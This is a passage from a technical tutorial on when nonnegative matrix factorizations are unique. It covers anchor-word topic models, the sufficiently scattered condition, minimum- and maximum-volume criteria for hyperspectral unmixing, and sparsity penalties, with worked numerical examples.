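The next step is to remove the chosen samples and run the method again. If each atom has several near-pure samples, the new choices will be close to the old ones. An old choice with no new choice close to it depended on a single sample. That sample may be an outlier or the only pure sample of a real component, so someone has to look at it.

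Neither check can prove that the corners are pure. Any exact data of rank 2 pass the first check with two atoms, including the 80/20 and 20/80 mixtures of the previous section, because the two outermost samples can always serve as atoms. If the dictionary has to be nonnegative, we can measure how much the answer depends on assuming pure samples by computing how far each atom could move outward. In the original example, (4, 0) lies on the boundary of the nonnegative orthant and can't move outward. The other atom could be anywhere from (1, 3) to (0, 4), and only the assumption of a pure sample places it at (1, 3). If that range is too wide to ignore, we need evidence from outside the data, such as a reference measurement of the pure substance.

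## Anchor words: a topic model with provable recovery

In a topic model, each column of X holds the relative frequencies of m words in one document. Each atom is a topic, which is a probability distribution over those words, and a document's code gives its mixture of topics, so the code sums to one. In *Learning Topic Models*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) assume that every topic has an "anchor word", which has probability at least p in that topic and zero in all others. Separable codes would instead require every topic to have a document about nothing else. Their example of an anchor word is "soccer" for a sports topic. Most articles about sport may never mention soccer, but any article that does must be at least partly about sport.

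This is separability for the transposed matrix, with words in place of data points. If we knew WH exactly, we could find the anchors by applying the methods of the previous section to its rows.

### Why the algorithm counts pairs of words

We don't know WH, because each document is only a small sample of words drawn from its column. A word with probability 1/1,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a 300-word document. If it appears once, its observed frequency is 1/300, more than three times its true probability. Collecting more documents doesn't improve these estimates, because each one adds a new column that is just as noisy. For the same reason, we can't recover the codes H to arbitrary accuracy, even if we know W. But all the documents share the same W, so we can pool them to estimate it.

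Arora and colleagues pool them through pairs of words. Draw two words at random from a document with code h. Given h, the two draws are independent, so the probability of drawing word i and then word j is (Wh)ᵢ(Wh)ⱼ. Averaging over documents gives the co-occurrence matrix

P = W R Wᵀ,

where R is the average of hhᵀ. Its entry (k, l) is the probability that the first word comes from topic k and the second from topic l. (Arora and colleagues write this as Q = ARAᵀ, but Q already stands for the matrix that blends atoms.) P always has m × m entries, so every extra document makes the estimate more accurate. Topics may also be correlated, as politics and economics are.

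Computing XXᵀ from the observed frequencies would pair each occurrence of a word with itself and inflate the diagonal. *Learning Topic Models* avoids this by splitting each document in half and taking one word of each pair from each half. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012) counts all ordered pairs of different positions. The document "goal win win" then has two goal–win pairs, two win–goal pairs and two win–win pairs, but no goal–goal pair because "goal" occurs only once.

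### Every row is a blend of the anchor rows

Divide each row of P by its sum. Row i then gives the distribution of the second word, w₂, when the first word, w₁, is i. Let z₁ be the topic that produced the first word. Once we know z₁, the first word itself gives no further information about the second, so

p(w₂ = j | w₁ = i) = Σₖ p(z₁ = k | w₁ = i) · p(w₂ = j | z₁ = k).

If word i is the anchor for topic k, then z₁ must be k, and row i is p(w₂ = j | z₁ = k). By the formula, every row is therefore a weighted average of the anchor rows, where the weights are the probabilities that that row's word came from each topic.

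These weights are unique if the anchor rows are linearly independent, which requires R to be invertible. If every document were exactly half sport and half politics, all the normalized rows would be identical, so there would be no distinct corners to find.

The practical algorithm has four steps:

1. Count the pairs and normalize the rows of P.
2. Find the anchors with the successive projection algorithm (SPA), adding a random projection beforehand to save time and a final pass that chooses each anchor again with the others fixed.
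3. Write every other row as a weighted average of the anchor rows, as closely as possible. The version called RecoverL2 minimizes the squared error, and RecoverKL minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.
4. Turn the weights into topics with Bayes' rule.

### Two topics and four words

Suppose the true topics are these:

| Word | Sport | Politics |
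|---|---|---|
| goalkeeper | 0.2 | 0 |
| senator | 0 | 0.4 |
| win | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| campaign | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Let 30% of the documents be only about sport, 30% only about politics, and 40% an even mixture. R then has 0.4 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it. With unlimited data, the pair counts would give these normalized rows:

| First word | Its frequency | goalkeeper | senator | win | campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
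| goalkeeper | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| senator | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| win | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| campaign | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The first anchor is "goalkeeper", which has the longest row, with length 0.60. After we subtract each other row's component in that direction, "senator" has length 0.34, "campaign" 0.23 and "win" 0.09, so the second anchor is "senator". Taking the two longest original rows would have given "goalkeeper" and "win".

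**Regression on the anchor rows gives the weights for the other words.** The row for "win" is 0.75 times the "goalkeeper" row plus 0.25 times the "senator" row. In the first column, for example, 0.75 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.13. The weights for "campaign" are 1/3 and 2/3. So 75% of the occurrences of "win" and a third of those of "campaign" come from the sport topic.

Bayes' rule converts these weights into topics. Multiplying each word's sport weight by its frequency gives 0.1 for "goalkeeper", 0 for "senator", 0.3 for "win" and 0.1 for "campaign". These add up to 0.5, the share of sport in the corpus. Dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.2, 0, 0.6 and 0.2, the true sport topic. The same calculation with the politics weights gives 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

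We can also recover R from the anchors. "Goalkeeper" has probability 0.2 in the sport topic, and both words in a pair are "goalkeeper" with probability 0.016, so R's first entry is 0.016/0.2² = 0.4.

*Learning Topic Models* used a slower and less stable procedure. It solved a linear program for each word to find the anchors, then recovered W by inverting the anchors' small block of P. With limited data, the inversion can produce negative probabilities, and it uses only the anchors' rows of P.

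### How many documents the guarantee requires

Let N be the number of words per document and ε the largest acceptable error in any entry of W. Arora and colleagues prove that their original algorithm succeeds if the number of documents is at least a constant times the larger of

log m · a⁴r⁶ / (ε²p⁶γ²N) and log r · a²r⁴ / γ².

Here a is the ratio between the average shares of the most and least common topics, and γ measures how far R is from being singular. The vocabulary size m enters only through its logarithm, but halving the anchors' probability p multiplies the first expression by 64, and so does doubling the number of topics. Longer documents reduce only the first expression. The second remains because learning how topics combine requires enough documents, however long each one is.

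The bound is too large to be useful as an actual number of documents. With 100 topics and anchor words of probability 0.01, the factor r⁶/p⁶ alone is 10²⁴. The theorem matters because it shows that the required data and computing time grow polynomially, whereas finding the maximum-likelihood topics is NP-hard even for two topics. A similar proof for the practical algorithm gives a bound that grows with r³ instead of r⁶ but depends more strongly on γ.

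### The 2012 comparison with Gibbs sampling

Arora and colleagues compared the practical algorithm with Gibbs sampling, then a standard way to fit topic models. Gibbs sampling repeatedly reassigns each word to a topic at random, with probabilities set by the current estimates. The comparison used 295,000 *New York Times* articles with a vocabulary of 15,000 words, and 1,100 abstracts from the machine-learning conference NIPS with a vocabulary of 2,500.

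They also generated artificial documents from 100-topic models fitted to each corpus, so that they could measure errors against known topics. On artificial NIPS documents, RecoverL2 took 33 to 50 seconds across the corpus sizes they tried, while Gibbs sampling's time grew in proportion to the corpus size. Gibbs sampling recovered the topics more accurately from small corpora, but the new algorithms matched or beat it with more data, for example after about 40,000 artificial NIPS documents.

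On the real documents, Gibbs sampling predicted unseen text slightly better than the new algorithms did. The new algorithms' topics were more coherent, meaning that a topic's top words occurred in the same documents more often, but different topics shared more top words. The new algorithms were also at least ten times faster, so these were good results for their time.

Tests on the artificial documents also showed how much the anchor assumption matters. The topics used to generate them came from fitted models, so they might not have had anchors. The original recovery procedure made errors even with the exact P. When Arora and colleagues added an artificial anchor to each topic, its error fell to zero and the new algorithms' error fell almost to zero. Each artificial anchor was as probable as its topic's most common word, far more probable than one could expect a real anchor to be.

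### What happens when an anchor is missing

Let us change the example so that sport also uses the word "senator". Politics then has no anchor. The algorithm still picks "goalkeeper" and "senator", because they remain the two extreme rows, and treats both as pure:

| Word | True sport | True politics | Recovered sport | Recovered politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goalkeeper | 0.2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
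| senator | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| win | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| campaign | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.4 |

The algorithm recovers the correct word probabilities for politics, even though politics is the topic without an anchor. It gets the sport topic wrong because it attributes part of that topic to politics, whose estimated share of the corpus rises from 50% to 62.5%. The recovered topics still reproduce P exactly.

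Another objection is that the algorithm may pick rare or odd words as anchors, since common words usually occur in several topics and so can't be anchors. *Tandem Anchoring* (Lund, Cook and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Amazon product reviews, where "backpack" is a good anchor for camera bags because the reviews don't cover ordinary backpacks. "Camera" gives a general camera topic, and "bag" brings in bags for diaper pails.

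Searching for extreme rows also favors unusual text. RecoverL2's 100 topics from the *New York Times* include one with the top words "dog jump show quick brown fox", presumably from a typing exercise. Four others consist mainly of Spanish words, and all four are closest to the same Gibbs topic. Such topics may describe real documents, but they use up anchors that could have gone to larger subjects.

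### Recovery without anchor words

Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016), in *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, also factor the co-occurrence matrix but do not assume anchor words. They choose the exact factorization P = WRWᵀ with the smallest |det R| among those in which every topic is nonnegative and sums to one.

When anchors exist, any other solution has topics WB for some invertible matrix B, and its version of R has determinant det R/(det B)². The anchor rows of W are multiples of the unit vectors, so WB can be nonnegative only if B is. The columns of B must also sum to one, so |det B| is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when B just reorders the topics. Any other B increases the determinant, which is why this method works.

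Huang and colleagues prove that the same criterion works under the weaker sufficiently scattered condition, which allows every word to belong to several topics if enough words are absent from each topic. With two topics, however, this condition is no weaker than requiring anchors. In the example with the missing anchor, the determinant is about 0.084 for the wrong solution and 0.15 for the true one, so the criterion would also select the wrong solution.

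They tested their algorithm, AnchorFree, on news articles that each belonged to a single category. With five categories from the TDT2 news collection, grouping the articles by their estimated topics matched the true categories with 92% accuracy, compared with 62–64% for four anchor-based methods. In one run, an anchor-based method chose "predicts", "slipping", "cleansing", "strangled" and "tenday" as its anchor words, and two of its five topics largely overlapped. With 25 categories, AnchorFree's accuracy was 74%, compared with at most 47% for the other methods, but its topics shared about twice as many top words with one another as most other methods' topics did. On a second collection, from Reuters, AnchorFree was again the most accurate, but an anchor-based method had the most coherent topics. AnchorFree's optimization problem is nonconvex, so the algorithm may not find the best solution.

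Other methods count triples of words instead of pairs. According to *Efficient Topic Model Estimation under Heavy-Tailed Document Lengths* (2026), these methods require only linearly independent topics, not anchor words. Huang and colleagues object that reliable triple counts require much more data and that early versions of the methods assumed uncorrelated topics, although later work has extended the methods to more realistic correlations.

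### Letting people choose the anchors

Lund and colleagues keep the anchor algorithm but let users combine several words into one anchor, such as "camera" and "bag". They merge the words' rows with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest value. If "diaper" has probability 0.1 in the row for "bag" but 0.001 in the row for "camera", the ordinary average is about 0.05, while the harmonic mean is about 0.002. The combined anchor therefore keeps mainly the words that occur with both.

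Twenty students used the method to improve topics for 18,846 posts from 20 internet discussion groups. Topics from their multiword anchors predicted a post's group better than topics from their single-word anchors, but coherence didn't differ significantly. Only 55% of the students preferred the final multiword topics, though all preferred their edited topics to the automatic ones. The user supplies the additional information that determines the topics, but the theoretical guarantee still holds only if each combined row matches the row of a real topic.

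### Better estimates under the same assumption

Later statistical work still assumes anchor words but makes much better use of limited data. *Using SVD for Topic Modeling* (2017) introduced Topic-SCORE, which computes the first r left singular vectors of X, giving each word r coordinates. Dividing a word's coordinates by the first one removes most of the effect of the word's overall frequency. Without noise, the words then lie in a simplex with the anchors at its corners. The paper proves that the total error in the estimated topics shrinks at the best possible rate.

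*A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models* (2018) also estimates the number of topics and allows "quasi-anchor" words, which belong almost entirely to one topic. These optimality results describe the best any method can do if anchors exist. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) notes that many anchor-based methods have no obvious extension to weaker conditions.

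Rare anchors remain difficult to detect. *Poisson-Process Topic Model for Integrating Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) represents words as points in a space where related words lie close together, and looks for anchor regions instead of single anchor words. On 2,106 Associated Press articles, it found an entertainment topic that Topic-SCORE had missed. The paper suggests that the topic's vocabulary may be too spread out to detect from word counts alone.

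### Do real corpora contain anchors?

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (2015) gives two reasons to expect approximate anchors. Topics fitted by standard methods often look nearly separable, and if topics are drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution, approximate anchors become almost certain as the vocabulary grows much faster than the number of topics. But the fitted topics depend partly on the fitting method's assumptions, and real topics are not independent draws. *Learning Topic Models: Identifiability and Finite-Sample Analysis* (2021) argues that real topics are often not separable because they are correlated and share keywords.

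The most direct evidence comes from Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues (2025), who show in *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models* that data can contradict the assumption, given the correct number of topics. As with pure samples, having more corners than topics rules out anchors, and this can happen only with three or more topics. The researchers tested two datasets from the Federal Reserve's discussions of monetary policy and rejected the existence of anchors in one. Failing to reject it in the other doesn't prove that anchors exist there, and two specialized datasets can't show how common anchors are in news or web text.

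Anyone who doubts the assumption can instead report the uncertainty that remains without it. Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit compute the largest and smallest values that a quantity of interest can take across all nonnegative factorizations of the estimated word frequencies. They applied this method to earlier research on how greater transparency changed the Federal Reserve's discussions. The range between the two values applies the chemists' idea of a feasible region to a conclusion drawn from the topics rather than to the topics themselves.

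## Recovery without pure samples: scattered codes and minimum volume

When no sample is pure, the atoms lie outside the data, and we have to infer their positions from the data's overall shape. The sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) requires the codes to be spread widely enough to make this possible. It does not restrict the atoms themselves.

### The condition and its geometry

Let e be the vector of ones, so that eᵀx is the sum of the entries of x. The SSC uses the same round cone as Donoho and Stodden's uniqueness theorem, but places it in the space of codes:

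C = {x : eᵀx ≥ √(r−1) ‖x‖}.

Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, define the condition in two parts:

- **SSC1.** The cone of the codes, cone(H), contains C.
- **SSC2.** If a vector q has a nonnegative product with every code and eᵀq = ‖q‖, then q is a multiple of a unit vector.

In the earlier picture with three atoms, C is the circle inscribed in the triangle of possible codes, and the triangle's corners are pure samples. SSC1 requires the smallest convex polygon containing the codes to cover this circle. If the data included all three pure samples, the polygon would be the whole triangle, but SSC1 can hold without them.

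The circle touches each side of the triangle at its midpoint, for example at (0, 1/2, 1/2), so the polygon must reach every side. With r atoms, the points of contact are the equal mixtures of all atoms but one. The codes can cover such a point only if some of them lie on the same facet. Gillis and Luce note that every row of H needs at least r − 1 zeros, so each atom must be absent from at least r − 1 data points. With two atoms, as with two topics, the SSC requires pure samples.

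SSC2 rules out ties. In the triangle picture, a vector q with eᵀq = ‖q‖ represents a line tangent to the circle. If q also has a nonnegative inner product with every code, all the codes lie on one side of that line. The three sides of the triangle are such lines, and SSC2 requires that there be no others.

### When both factors are scattered

Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved in 2014 that an NMF with r atoms is unique if H and Wᵀ both satisfy the SSC. A short argument shows why. Both factors have rank r, so any other solution has the form (WQ)(Q⁻¹H). Let q_k be column k of Q, and let a_k be row k of Q⁻¹. Since WQ is nonnegative, q_k has a nonnegative product with every row of W. By the duality argument used for Donoho and Stodden's theorem, SSC1 then gives eᵀq_k ≥ ‖q_k‖. The same reasoning applied to H gives eᵀa_k ≥ ‖a_k‖. Therefore

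1 = |det Q| · |det Q⁻¹| ≤ ∏ ‖q_k‖ ‖a_k‖ ≤ ∏ (eᵀq_k)(eᵀa_k) ≤ 1.

The first inequality is Hadamard's, which bounds a determinant by the product of the lengths of its rows or columns. The last one holds because the r numbers (eᵀq_k)(eᵀa_k) sum to eᵀQQ⁻¹e = r, so their average is 1 and their product is at most 1. All these quantities must then be equal, and SSC2 makes every a_k a multiple of a unit vector. So Q can only reorder and rescale the atoms.

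This theorem works without pure samples, but it requires zeros in both the dictionary and the codes. Each atom must be zero in at least r − 1 measurements, which excludes most spectra of ground materials.

### Craig's idea: the smallest simplex around the data

A hyperspectral camera records how much light each pixel reflects at a hundred or more wavelengths. If a pixel covers several materials, its spectrum is roughly the average of their spectra, weighted by their shares of the area. These shares are the codes, so the codes are nonnegative and sum to one. Specialists call the material spectra "endmembers", the shares "abundances", and the task of recovering both from the image "hyperspectral unmixing".

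Every pixel lies in the simplex whose corners are the endmembers, which is a triangle for three endmembers and a tetrahedron for four. In the 1990s, Craig proposed choosing the smallest-volume simplex that encloses all the pixels. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, point out that mathematical geologists had described the same intuition earlier. They add that in simulations the method often recovered the right endmembers without pure pixels, although it was unclear why.

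In symbols, the minimum-volume criterion is

minimise det(WᵀW) subject to X = WH, H ≥ 0, and every code summing to one.

The determinant is (r!)² times the squared volume of the solid whose corners are the atoms and the origin. The simplices formed by the candidate atoms all lie in the same flat space, at the same distance from the origin, so the smallest simplex has the smallest determinant.

If the true codes satisfy the SSC and W has full column rank, the true factorization is the only solution, up to the order of the atoms. The proof compares it with any other feasible solution, whose codes are AH and whose dictionary is WA⁻¹ for some invertible A:

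1. The new codes are nonnegative, so each row of A has a nonnegative product with every old code. By SSC1, the sum of each row is at least its length.
2. The codes sum to one both before and after the change, so every column of A sums to one. The r row sums therefore add up to r, and their product is at most 1.
3. By Hadamard's inequality, |det A| is at most the product of the row lengths, which is at most the product of the row sums. Hence |det A| ≤ 1.
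4. The new determinant is det(WᵀW)/(det A)², so it is never smaller than the old one. If they are equal, SSC2 forces the rows of A to be unit vectors, and A only reorders the atoms.

The theorem doesn't depend on the signs of W, so it also covers semi-nonnegative factorizations. Signed dictionaries occur in practice, for example in detecting communities in a network. A tutorial by Fu and colleagues explains that the leading eigenvectors of the network's connection matrix are approximately a signed matrix times each member's shares in the communities, which are nonnegative and sum to one. Nonnegative codes alone would let us push the atoms outward without limit, and minimizing the volume prevents this.

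Full column rank is a stricter requirement, because det(WᵀW) is zero whenever the dictionary's atoms are linearly dependent. The atoms therefore cannot outnumber the dimensions, except when the codes sum to one. In that case, appending a 1 to every data point allows one extra atom, so three atoms can form a triangle in a plane. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has far more atoms than dimensions, so this theorem does not apply to it.

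### Six mixtures and two triangles

Let r = 3, and let the codes be the six arrangements of (α, 1, 0), with α between 0 and 1. Dividing each code by 1 + α makes its entries sum to one. Two codes then lie on each side of the triangle, and the six are the corners of a hexagon. At α = 0 they are pure samples, and at α = 1 each pair merges at the midpoint of its side.

We get the hexagon by cutting off the corners of the triangle where one entry exceeds 1/(1 + α). On the inscribed circle, the largest value of any entry is 2/3, so the hexagon contains the circle if 1/(1 + α) ≥ 2/3, that is, if α ≤ 1/2. If α < 1/2, the cuts don't touch the circle, and the codes satisfy both parts of the SSC.

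If we extend the three cuts until they meet, they form a second triangle, upside down relative to the original. It also encloses all six samples. Its corners are the arrangements of (1, 1, α − 1)/(1 + α), so one of the new atoms is

(w₁ + w₂ − (1 − α)w₃)/(1 + α),

and its area is ((2 − α)/(1 + α))² times that of the true triangle.

| α | Largest share of one atom in a sample | Area of the upside-down triangle (true triangle = 1) | Minimum-volume solution |
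|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77% | 1.71 | true atoms |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.00 | tie |
| 0.7 | 59% | 0.58 | wrong atoms |

At α = 0.7, the criterion returns the upside-down triangle, and this is provably its only solution. With the new atoms, the codes of the six samples are the permutations of (0.3, 1, 0), divided by 1.3. These codes satisfy the SSC, so the theorem applies to the wrong atoms. In general, the data for α and the true atoms are identical to the data for 1 − α and the upside-down atoms. So without restrictions on the dictionary, we cannot tell from X which triangle is right. Choosing the smaller one amounts to assuming that the samples are fairly pure.

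Requiring a nonnegative dictionary sometimes rules out the wrong triangle, because its atoms can have negative entries. At α = 0.7, those atoms are nonnegative only if w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0.3w₃ at every measurement, and likewise with w₁, w₂ and w₃ exchanged. A wavelength at which only one material reflects light would therefore exclude the wrong triangle. But if the three reflectances differ by at most a factor of six at every wavelength, the wrong atoms are nonnegative too.

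At α = 1/2 the hexagon is regular, and the circle touches all six of its sides. SSC1 still holds. The vector q = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) has length 1, and its entries sum to 1. Its dot product is zero with (1, 1/2, 0) and (1, 0, 1/2), and positive with the other four codes. Since q is not a coordinate vector such as (1, 0, 0), SSC2 fails, which correctly excludes the tie. The same tie explains why Laurberg and colleagues' 6 × 6 matrix, built from the arrangements of (1, 0.3, 0), loses its uniqueness when we replace 0.3 with 0.5.

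### How pure the pixels have to be

Lin and colleagues applied this to images in which, for every ordered pair of materials, some pixel contains only those two and more than half of it is the first. With three materials, recovery is guaranteed if the larger share in each of these pixels exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as α < 1/2. With four or more materials, any share above one half is enough, but the image has to contain more combinations. For r materials, it needs up to r(r − 1) different pixels, or 12 for four materials and 90 for ten.

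Two measures of purity for general images are based on the length of a code. A pure code has length 1, and an even mixture of all r materials has length 1/√r. The best purity, ρ, is the length of the longest code in the data. The uniform purity, γ, is the largest length, up to 1, such that the convex hull of the data's codes contains every possible code of that length or less. With at least three materials, minimum volume recovers the endmembers if γ > 1/√(r−1) and fails to determine them if ρ ≤ 1/√(r−1). It fails because all the codes then fit inside a ball, and a smallest simplex around the ball can be rotated about the ball's center and still contain the codes, with the same volume.

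The hexagon with α = 0.7 falls between these two conditions. Its ρ of 0.72 is above the threshold of 0.71, but its γ of 0.66 is below it, and we have seen that the criterion fails. Having some fairly pure pixels is not enough if the corners of the triangle are cut too deeply. Computing γ is NP-hard in general, but Lin and colleagues report that recovery is likely when an image has many pixels whose mixtures spread continuously over a wide enough range.

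### Which sums to fix

Without a rule for the scale of the factors, we could make the determinant as small as we like by shrinking the atoms and enlarging the codes. We can fix the scale by requiring each code to sum to one, which is natural when the codes are shares. For other data, we can rescale every data point to sum to one, provided the dictionary is nonnegative. We can also require each atom's entries to sum to one. This again makes the columns of A sum to one, so the same proof works. This rule suits nonnegative atoms, but the entries of a signed atom might sum to zero, and then no rescaling makes them sum to one.

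Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, instead make each atom's codes sum to one across the dataset. Each row of A then sums to one, and step 2 of the proof becomes immediate. We can always arrange this by rescaling the atoms, even signed ones, without changing the data. They consider this an advantage because rescaling data points can amplify noise. The simplex picture no longer applies, since the codes of a single data point can have any sum.

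However, the theorem then requires the codes to satisfy the SSC after the rescaling. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh and Gillis, 2026) shows that rescaling can make codes that satisfied the SSC violate it. In its example, the columns of H are the codes of five samples: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.4, 0, 0.6), (0, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

These codes satisfy the SSC, but they no longer satisfy it after we divide each row of H by its sum. The problem gets worse if the last sample appears ten times. The third row then sums to 9.2 and the others to 2.4, so the rescaling shrinks the third atom's codes much more than the rest. For one choice of dictionary, Vu Thanh and Gillis find a wrong solution with determinant 0.41, compared with 1 for the true one.

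The nine extra copies add no information and leave the cone of the codes unchanged. Under this rule, they still affect the answer and make the most abundant material harder to recover. Copies make no difference if each data point's code must sum to one, so that rule is safer whenever the data allow it.

### Checking the condition

Gillis and Luce turn the SSC into an optimization problem. They begin with a cheap test of whether cone(H) contains the points where C touches the facets, which takes one linear program per atom. If the codes pass, the next step is to

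maximise ‖x‖ subject to eᵀx = 1 and xᵀh ≥ 0 for every code h.

The SSC holds exactly when the maximum length is 1 and only the unit vectors reach it. For the hexagon, the region of allowed x has six corners. Three are the unit vectors, and the others are the permutations of (−α, 1, 1)/(2 − α). These have length 0.85 at α = 0.3, exactly 1 at α = 0.5 and 1.21 at α = 0.7. The quick test does not detect the failure at 0.7, because the hexagon always contains the midpoints of the triangle's sides.

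A region in many dimensions can have a huge number of corners, and checking the SSC is NP-hard in general. Gillis and Luce use Gurobi, a commercial optimizer that can search for a global maximum. It replaces each product of two variables with linear upper and lower bounds, then splits the variables' ranges into smaller pieces to tighten those bounds. Since any x longer than 1 disproves the SSC, the search can stop as soon as it finds one. If the search runs out of time without finding one, that is some evidence for the SSC but not a proof.

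The tests used random codes with k nonzero entries each, and 20 matrices for every setting. With up to ten atoms and ten samples per atom, the SSC check took at most 6.3 seconds on average. With 20 atoms, many runs reached the five-minute limit, especially for k near the point where the SSC starts to fail. When samples were scarce, some matrices passed the quicker test without satisfying the SSC, including seven of the 20 with eight or nine atoms, five samples per atom and k = 4.

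Gillis and Luce also fitted minimum-volume factorizations to five well-known hyperspectral images and checked the resulting codes:

| Image | Atoms | Zeros in H | Passes the cheap test | Satisfies the SSC | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samson | 3 | 40% | no | no | 0.0 |
| Terrain | 4 | 40% | yes | no | 2 |
| Jasper Ridge | 4 | 45% | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| Urban | 6 | 50% | yes | yes | 9 |
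| San Diego airport | 7 | 53% | yes | yes | 14 |

For the last three images, the fitted factorization is the unique minimum-volume solution for the fitted matrix WH. This guarantee does not extend to the original noisy image or show that the atoms are the real materials. On the hexagon data with α = 0.7, for example, minimum volume would return the wrong atoms, and their codes, the arrangements of (0.3, 1, 0), would still pass the same check. We need outside evidence to know whether the pixels were pure enough for minimum volume to be the right criterion.

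### Noise and the expanded condition

When codes barely satisfy the SSC, a little noise can make the wrong triangle smaller than the true one. At α = 0.49, the upside-down triangle is only 2.7% larger than the true one. If errors move each sample along its side of the triangle by 0.9% of the side's length, the data match those for α = 0.51, where the upside-down triangle is the smaller one.

*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* therefore asks the codes to cover a larger set,

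C_p = {x ≥ 0 : eᵀx ≥ p‖x‖}, with 1 ≤ p < √(r−1).

In the triangle picture, this region is a circle larger than the inscribed one, with the parts outside the triangle removed. At p = 1 it covers the whole triangle, so the condition requires a pure sample for every atom. As p rises toward √(r−1), the region shrinks to the inscribed circle. The smallest p for which the codes satisfy the condition is 1/γ, where γ is Lin and colleagues' uniform purity. For the hexagon with α = 0.3, this p is 1.27, compared with √2 ≈ 1.41 for the inscribed circle. With three or more atoms, codes that satisfy the SSC always satisfy the expanded condition for some p below √(r−1), but p may be so close to that limit that the margin is useless.

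The paper studies a version of the criterion that allows a misfit. Among all factorizations whose codes sum to one and whose error in each data point has length at most ε, it selects the one with the smallest det(WᵀW). The theorem assumes that the true codes satisfy the expanded condition, that the noise in each data point is also at most ε, and that W has full column rank. Let σ be the smallest singular value of W, ‖W‖ the largest, and q = √(r − p²). If

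ε ≤ constant × (min(q, √2) − 1)² · σq² / (r^(9/2) p²),

then, after matching, every recovered atom lies within

constant × ‖W‖ · √( ε r^(7/2) p² / (σ q² min(q² − 1, 1)) )

of the true one. As p approaches √(r−1), q approaches 1 and the permitted noise falls to zero, which agrees with the example. The error bound grows with the square root of the noise, so halving it takes a quarter of the noise.

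These bounds are too loose to use as numerical tolerances. The factor r^(9/2) is about 1,400 for five atoms and 32,000 for ten, and the paper leaves open whether better bounds exist. Still, the theorem is the first to prove that minimum volume is stable when the codes are scattered with some margin. With pure samples, where the error is proportional to ε, the permitted noise is a constant times σ/(r√r). This is more noise than the guarantee for the successive projection algorithm allows when the squared condition number of W exceeds r.

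The theorem also assumes that we find the global minimum. Finding the smallest enclosing simplex is NP-hard in general, although polynomial-time algorithms exist for up to four atoms and for data with pure samples. We don't yet know whether the expanded condition makes the problem easier.

### Maximising the volume of the codes

People usually minimise the squared fitting error plus λ log det(WᵀW + δI), where λ sets the weight of the volume term and δ keeps the logarithm finite. Vu Thanh and Gillis show how this can distort the estimated spectra of dim materials. In the Samson image, water reflects little light, so shrinking its spectrum reduces the volume while barely increasing the fitting error. With λ = 1, the fitted water spectrum had 24 zeros, although real water reflects some light at every wavelength. In the Moffett image, setting λ = 50 removed one of the three materials.

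They propose maximising det(HHᵀ) instead of minimising det(WᵀW). For exact data the two criteria are equivalent, because replacing the dictionary W with WQ and the codes H with Q⁻¹H multiplies det(WᵀW) by (det Q)² and divides det(HHᵀ) by the same number. The factorization with the smallest det(WᵀW) therefore has the largest det(HHᵀ), and the SSC guarantees uniqueness under both criteria.

When the data are noisy, a large λ shrinks the dictionary toward zero in the minimum-volume method, whereas in the maximum-volume method it pushes the codes toward zeros and ones, until every pixel belongs to a single material and all materials cover equally many pixels. Real materials rarely cover equal areas, so Vu Thanh and Gillis also tried a normalised version, which scales each atom's row of codes to length one before computing the determinant. This removes the preference for equal areas and the requirement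 that codes sum to one, but nobody has proved that the normalised version is identifiable.

They compared the methods on synthetic mixtures of five material spectra from the US Geological Survey, with 20 datasets for each setting and three levels of noise. They scored each method by its worst atom, the one with the largest angle between the true and recovered spectra. Maximum volume did best when the codes summed to one, followed by the normalized version. When they varied pixel brightness so that the codes no longer summed to one, the normalized version outperformed minimum volume. The test used very sparse codes, with most of each pixel's weight on one or two materials, which favors methods that push codes toward zeros and ones.

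On the Samson and Moffett images, the normalised version separated water, soil and trees more cleanly than the other two. The comparison relied on published reference maps, which Vu Thanh and Gillis warn are not real ground truth. On Jasper Ridge, separating water from road needed a larger λ, but the larger value also assigned mixed pixels of trees and soil to a single material. Adding a fifth atom, which turned out to be a blend of trees and soil, solved the problem. Results for more complicated images such as Jasper Ridge varied slightly with the starting point and the settings.

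## Adding a sparsity constraint

Minimum volume needs well-scattered codes because it uses only the outermost samples. If the samples are too mixed to meet this condition, the zeros in their codes can provide more information. A pixel rarely contains every material in an image, and a document rarely covers every topic, so many codes should contain zeros and therefore lie on the facets of the nonnegative orthant.

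### Sparsity as a penalty

Hoyer, in *Non-negative Sparse Coding*, added a charge for large codes to the squared error of NMF:

minimize ½‖X − WH‖² + λ × (sum of all entries of H), with W ≥ 0, H ≥ 0 and every atom of length one.

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the constraint on the atoms' length, we could make the penalty arbitrarily small by enlarging the atoms and shrinking the codes.

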